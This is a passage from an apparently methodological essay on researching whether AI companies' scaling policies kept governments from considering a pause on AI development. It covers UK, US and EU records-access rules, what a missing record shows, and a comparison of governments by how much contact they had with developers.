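In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a department for recorded information, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. Section 35 allows it to withhold papers about the making of government policy if the public interest favours secrecy. The argument for secrecy usually weakens once ministers have settled the policy. The government that hosted the Bletchley summit left office in July 2024, so a request has a better chance now than it had in 2023. Departments can refuse requests that would take too long to answer, so it is best to ask for a few specific items, such as the drafts of the eight policies from 1 and 2 November. Papers chosen for permanent preservation normally go to the National Archives within 20 years, so those from 2023 should be there by about 2043.

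The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies such as the State and Commerce Departments, but not Congress or the president's closest advisers. Agencies may withhold advice that officials gave before a decision until the record is 25 years old. State Department emails about Gladstone AI's proposed limit on training compute would be worth requesting, though officials would probably claim this exemption for some of them. White House papers fall under the Presidential Records Act. The public can begin to request them five years after a president leaves office, which is January 2030 for Joe Biden's papers. A president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving, which is January 2037 for Biden.

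In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents a right to request documents from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. These institutions must normally answer within 15 working days. They may withhold internal opinions if disclosure would seriously undermine their decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. Their historical archives generally open after 30 years, so papers from 2023 would become available in about 2053.

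All three systems protect internal advice, where officials would be most likely to explain the absence of a pause. Documents that outsiders submit are often easier to get. TIME magazine, for example, obtained OpenAI's paper on the AI Act through a records request. Evidence of lobbying will therefore tend to come out years before evidence about China, much of which is classified. A researcher who relied only on documents available in the 2020s would probably overestimate the influence of companies.

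### When a missing record means something

Failure to find a document is informative only if it would probably have turned up had it existed. An official must have written it, the department must have kept it, and someone must have released it. Suppose displacement did occur, and the chances of these three steps are 30%, 90% and 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05

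The researcher would then find nothing 95% of the time even if the explanation was true. If the archive later opened and the chance of release rose to 90%, the chance of finding the document would rise to about 24%. Finding nothing would then be stronger evidence against the explanation, but still weak.

Other absences are stronger evidence. Governments keep careful records of spending, so the lack of any budget for verifying a pause is good evidence that nobody was working on it openly. A formal options paper should list the serious alternatives, so if every draft omits a pause, the officials who wrote it probably never seriously considered one.

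The wording of a refusal can also help. If a British department replies that it holds no such information, that is evidence that none exists, provided the department searched properly. Ministers and advisers may still have discussed the matter in private messages and deleted them. If the department withholds a document, it confirms that it holds something. If it refuses to confirm or deny that it holds the information, as sometimes happens on security matters, the researcher learns nothing.

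### Comparing governments

Every government had some exposure to scaling policies, but some had much closer contact than others with the companies that wrote them. If scaling policies kept governments from examining a pause, those with little contact should have been more likely than the others to examine one as their concern about severe risks grew.

The researcher should measure each government's exposure to scaling policies before looking at how it treated a pause. One crude measure is attendance at events such as the session on safety testing on 2 November 2023, for which the UK Government named the participating governments and companies. The researcher could add the number of official meetings with developers that had scaling policies, and whether people who had helped to write such policies were advising the government. The measure should exclude the use of scaling-policy language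 in official papers, because that is one of the effects under study.

The outcome could be the share of a government's papers on severe AI risks that discuss halting development, with copied papers counted once. The estimated effect of exposure is then

(after − before, high exposure) − (after − before, low exposure)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that no papers in either group discussed a halt before September 2023, and that the share then rose to 2% among highly exposed governments and 12% among the others. The estimate would be 2 − 12 = −10 percentage points, which would support displacement. If both groups rose to 12%, exposure would seem to have made no difference. If both stayed at zero, other causes were probably enough to sustain the neglect, at least among the less exposed governments.

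Exposure was not random, which complicates the comparison. Governments that met developers often were also more likely to host AI companies and want their investment, which could make displacement look stronger than it was. They also tended to worry more about catastrophe, which could hide a real effect by making them more willing to discuss a halt. The researcher should therefore compare governments with similar industries and levels of concern. Even then, less exposed governments might have copied British papers or signed the same summit declarations, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

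Perhaps a dozen governments would be suitable, so the result would be suggestive at best. Comparing ministries within one country would avoid some of these problems, because they share a prime minister, an economy and allies. In Britain, the technology department dealt with developers constantly, while defence and foreign affairs officials probably did so less. If defence and foreign affairs officials examined a pause in 2023 or 2024 and the technology department did not, displacement would become more plausible. But defence officials also think more about rivals, so their reasons for considering a pause would matter as much as whether they considered one.
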